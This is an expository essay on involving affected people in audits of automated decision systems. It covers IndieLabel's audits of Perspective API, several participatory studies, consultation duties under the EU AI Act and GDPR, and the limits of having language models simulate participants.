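Few people could test a system alone if it meant checking thousands of outputs. In 2022 Michelle Lam, then a Stanford graduate student, and her colleagues built IndieLabel, a tool that does most of the checking. *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), an article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), describes how they used it on Perspective API, which scores how toxic a comment is. Some publishers automatically reject comments based on these scores, so Perspective can be part of a simple automated decision system.

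The audit has four steps:

1. The participant rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The sample covers the whole range, with extra comments near the border between toxic and non-toxic.
2. A model learns from these ratings and predicts how she would rate a much larger set of comments. This takes about 30 seconds.
3. She chooses a topic, such as comments that contain a particular insult, and IndieLabel shows where Perspective's scores differ from her predicted ratings.
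4. She reads the examples, selects those that show a pattern, adds notes and produces a report for the developers.

An affected person can audit several topics in about half an hour. The audit uses her opinion as the standard and measures how far the software departs from it.

She has to read the examples because some of the disagreements will be mistakes in the model of her opinions. Suppose she would disagree with Perspective about 100 of 1,000 comments, and her personal model predicts her view correctly 85% of the time. IndieLabel would show her 85 of the real disagreements and 135 false ones (15% of the other 900), so fewer than four in ten of the disagreements she saw would be real.

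Lam's team recruited 17 people without technical training. The participants found the same kinds of problems that experts had found in earlier audits of Perspective, and some that the experts had not reported. For example, Perspective wrongly flagged comments about sensitive subjects such as race or sexual assault, and slurs that the targeted groups now use themselves. Seventeen people can't show how common these errors are, but a developer could check each one against the examples in the report.

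The participants also disagreed with one another. Some objected to a slur for people with an intellectual disability only when the writer used it as an insult, while others wanted it banned entirely. Lam considers these disagreements useful to developers, who then have to decide how the software should treat the word.

She suggests that the method could also work on software that rates job applicants. Candidates could rate 20 invented CVs, then see whether the software marks down career gaps more severely than they would. The method is less suitable for benefit decisions, because entitlement depends on the law and not on the participant's opinion. But some benefit decisions include a judgement that ordinary people can make, such as whether a parent was grossly negligent. The Dutch tax office often assumed gross negligence without checking. Parents could have read 20 anonymised files and said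 which looked like negligence.

### What participants notice

Affected people may question a definition that an expert would take as given. In *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026), 16 queer people at an AI conference examined four hypothetical systems in a 90-minute workshop. Groups of four had 30 minutes to sort possible harms into four kinds: what a system produces, what behaviour it encourages, whom it connects or separates, and the terms on which people use it. They also traced each harm to a stage of the system's development.

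One of the four systems removed sexually explicit images from social media, which makes it the closest to a decision system. The participants asked who had defined "sexually explicit", and by whose norms. They were concerned that the software would remove posts by drag performers and transgender people too often, and that others would stop posting for fear of removal. An evaluator who compared the software's decisions with the platform's own labels would miss both problems, because the labels would be based on the same definition and there would be no record of images that people chose not to post.

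The participants sometimes saw a case for using a system despite its dangers. They listed serious dangers of a therapy chatbot for queer young people, but acknowledged that it might be worth the risk for someone who couldn't safely see a therapist.

Pranav and colleagues did not compare the workshop with an expert audit, so they can't show that experts would have missed these harms. All the participants had technical backgrounds, and the shared worksheet may have led the groups to similar answers. The workshop produced good questions to ask about a real moderation system, but no evidence that any particular system does harm.

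Public school educators in Hawai'i helped decide what an audit of generative AI should look for. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four workshops in which 22 educators designed tools for auditing these systems. The state's schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and the teachers worried about misrepresentation. In one example, ChatGPT described Captain Cook's relations with the islands without mentioning that he tried to kidnap a ruling chief or that his crew brought deadly diseases.

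The teachers wanted tools that would identify the sources of an answer, show whether it reflected Western or Native Hawaiian accounts, and flag problems. They wanted more than an ordinary citation. They wanted to trace a source's genealogy, which is central to Hawaiian cultural practice. The study concerned lesson materials and didn't test decisions about people, but a benefit claimant could use something similar. Someone accused of owing money needs to know which record the accusation is based on, who created it, and why.

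Participants can also report outcomes that a system's logs may not contain. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) asked 26 American college students to report on their use of ChatGPT for two weeks. A browser extension linked each conversation to the student's purpose, an account of how it went and a satisfaction score. The average score was 4.19 out of 5, but the students did not achieve their goal in 23.1% of cases. Conversations with several exchanges failed at 2.5 times the rate of those with one, probably in part because people keep trying when the first answer doesn't help.

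The students chose which conversations to report, so 23.1% isn't ChatGPT's general failure rate. The gap between satisfaction and success is still a useful warning for a benefits office that surveys its claimants. People may rate a quick and polite service highly without knowing it has underpaid them.

### Imagining harm to someone else

Some studies ask people to anticipate harms they haven't experienced. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali used 40 short scenarios about biased software for hiring and medical diagnosis. Each scenario combined one of five types of bias, such as training data that leaves some people out, with one of four roles, such as an applicant or the software's developer. After a one-hour lecture, 251 students at two European universities each read two scenarios and chose up to two harms from a list.

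Respondents mostly chose the harms one would expect. When developers had tested hiring software on unrepresentative data, 72% said that an applicant would lose opportunities. When a diagnosis model was too simple, 80% chose harm to the patient's health.

The evidence linking particular biases to particular harms is weak. Tantalaki and colleagues tested, for each role in each field, whether the choice of harm depended on the type of bias. Only one of the eight results met the usual 5% significance threshold, and they accepted four more by using a 10% threshold. In those five cases, they highlighted 23 of 205 possible pairings of a bias with a harm, although about ten would have passed by chance. One of the 23 linked unrepresentative hiring data to "technology-facilitated violence" against the developer, a harm that about two people had chosen. The researchers describe these results as exploratory.

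ECHO is closer to the subject of automated decisions than the chatbot studies are, but its cases were invented and most of the students were computer scientists imagining someone else's position. They also had to choose harms from a fixed list, so they couldn't name one the researchers had left out. GPT-4 drafted the scenarios and answered the same questions, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'. The method could help a team discuss a design early on, but it can't replace asking rejected applicants what happened to them.

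### What the law requires

European law more often requires organisations to inform people than to consult them. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Deployers will also have to tell people when a system for one of the Act's listed uses makes, or helps make, a decision about them.

The European Commission's *Article 27*, the Act's text on fundamental rights impact assessments, requires a deployer to identify the groups its system is likely to affect but does not require it to consult them. Participation appears only in the European Commission's *Recital 96*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, under which deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of affected groups, "where appropriate". Courts can use a recital to interpret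 a law, but it creates no duty by itself, so a welfare office could comply without consulting anyone.

This was a political choice. Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University, writes that the Commission's original proposal included no such assessment, that the European Parliament added it, and that member states contested it. Parliament's version would have required most deployers to involve representatives of affected groups as far as possible and give them six weeks to respond.

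Article 35 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, goes slightly further. It requires an organisation assessing a risky use of personal data to seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives, but again only "where appropriate". The AI Act's current wording, reproduced in *Article 27* on an unofficial legal site, lets deployers refer to their data protection assessment or copy parts of it into the new one. Deployers could therefore reuse what they learned from consulting people, but they could also reuse an assessment made without consulting anyone.

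The Commission's AI Office still has to provide a questionnaire for these assessments, and critics want it to cover participation. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, called for meaningful engagement throughout the process and for public consultation on the questionnaire. In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), the Spanish consumer federation CECU criticises the article's minimal procedural safeguards. *Proposing PaFRIA*, by Ullstein, Hohendanner and colleagues, presents a participatory version of the assessment.

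Mantelero's note for EU-funded researchers includes a section on the role of participation, but deployers don't have to follow it. At an EU expert meeting in 2024, he had stressed the importance of expert-based assessment, according to Politecnico di Torino's *FRA Expert Meeting on Assessing High-Risk AI* (2025). An assessment can be both expert-based and participatory if experts rate the harms and affected people help decide which harms to assess.

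### Criticisms and remedies

Critics object that organisations use consultation to deflect opposition. A city can announce that it listened to residents and then build the system it had already planned, which will be harder to oppose after the announcement. Supporters of participation reply that companies can influence experts too. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) argues that companies have an incentive to choose auditors who suit them, which discourages auditors from challenging the status quo, while participants from marginalised communities can uncover what technical benchmarks miss. This holds only if someone other than the company selects the participants, because a company can also choose residents who suit it.

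Organisations would find it harder to use participation as cover if they published their response to each finding. CECU recommends documenting how participation influenced the final outcome. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* proposes a ledger that links each contribution to what it changed. The ledger must also identify experts and intermediaries who speak for a community, so that an organisation can't count a charity's policy officer as a claimant. For a model used by a benefits office, the record might show that claimants asked the office to test error rates for single parents, that the office refused, and why. The office could still give a poor reason, but a journalist or a court could then examine it.

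Participation is also work, and organisations often don't pay for it. The MonitrLLM students were encouraged to file a report every day for two weeks. In return, they entered a raffle for six $50 gift cards, an average of $11.54 per student or about $1.46 per report. That may be acceptable for students trying out a browser extension, but it would be a poor offer to a carer who has to pay for childcare to attend a workshop. Zhao and colleagues note that teachers often lack the time and training to check AI outputs, and argue that a community should share the work of auditing instead of burdening isolated individuals with it.

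Payment is the obvious remedy, though a benefits office would have to make sure the fee didn't reduce the claimant's benefit by counting as income. Participants also need to be able to withdraw. MonitrLLM lets its participants see and delete their reports at any time, which matters even more when a report describes a debt or an illness.

Another objection is that participants are seldom representative. The studies above relied on conference attendees, students and teachers. This matters less when the evaluator is looking for problems, because one credible report is enough to establish that a problem exists. If a problem affects 5% of claimants, a random group of 16 has a 56% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) of including at least one of them, and a group of 60 has a 95% chance. Recruiting people who have already had trouble with the system would find the problem sooner. But a group of volunteers or complainants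 can't show how common the problem is, or decide for everyone whether a false accusation is worse than a missed overpayment.

The best argument against giving a small group a veto is that twelve claimants could block a system that would pay thousands of others sooner. A right to refuse could instead suspend the system until an elected body had considered the objection and voted in public. In Amsterdam, such a rule would have sent the Participation Council's objection to the elected city council a year before city councillors first heard of the model, and the councillors could still have gone ahead with it.

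### Could simulated participants replace real ones?

Involving real people is slow and puts demands on participants who may be ill or short of money. A language model told to answer as a single mother on benefits can complete a thousand questionnaires overnight without making demands on a real one. Simulated participants may seem better than none when there is no budget for real ones.

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) used a language model to rate how severe, widespread and plausible many imagined AI harms were. Its researchers considered lay people the ideal raters but couldn't afford them at that scale, so they adjusted the model to match human ratings of 234 scenarios. They still asked real people which remedies they supported and how urgent these were.

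The human ratings hardly agreed with one another. Their average reliability was 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. A model can therefore match the average rating and still reflect almost nobody's view. For example, if half of a city's claimants rated unannounced home visits as harmless (1 out of 5) and half as a grave intrusion (5 out of 5), a model that always answered 3 would match the average, but an official reading its answers would wrongly conclude that claimants were mildly uneasy.

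Comparisons with real people suggest that language models often misrepresent the groups they are asked to speak for. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities in *Large Language Models That Replace Human Participants Can Harmfully Misportray and Flatten Identity Groups* (2025). Models asked to speak as a member of a group tended to give less varied answers than its members did, and their answers could resemble what outsiders think the group believes. The researchers attribute this to training, because much of the text about a group comes from people outside it and training rewards the most likely answer. Changing the prompts reduced these problems but did not remove them.

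*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human behaviour, also found that the leading models had limited ability, and it warns against relying on them where harm could result. Newer models may do better, but evaluators would need to check each one against real members of the group it simulates. This is hardest for the people evaluators most need to hear from, such as claimants who never answer surveys and rarely write about their lives online.

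Simulated participants can still help an evaluator prepare by showing that a question is confusing, or by suggesting harms for real participants to accept, correct or reject. That way, a paid two-hour session isn't wasted on a bad questionnaire. *SimBench* also objects that replacing marginalised people with a simulation takes away their chance to influence decisions that affect them, a problem that better models wouldn't solve.
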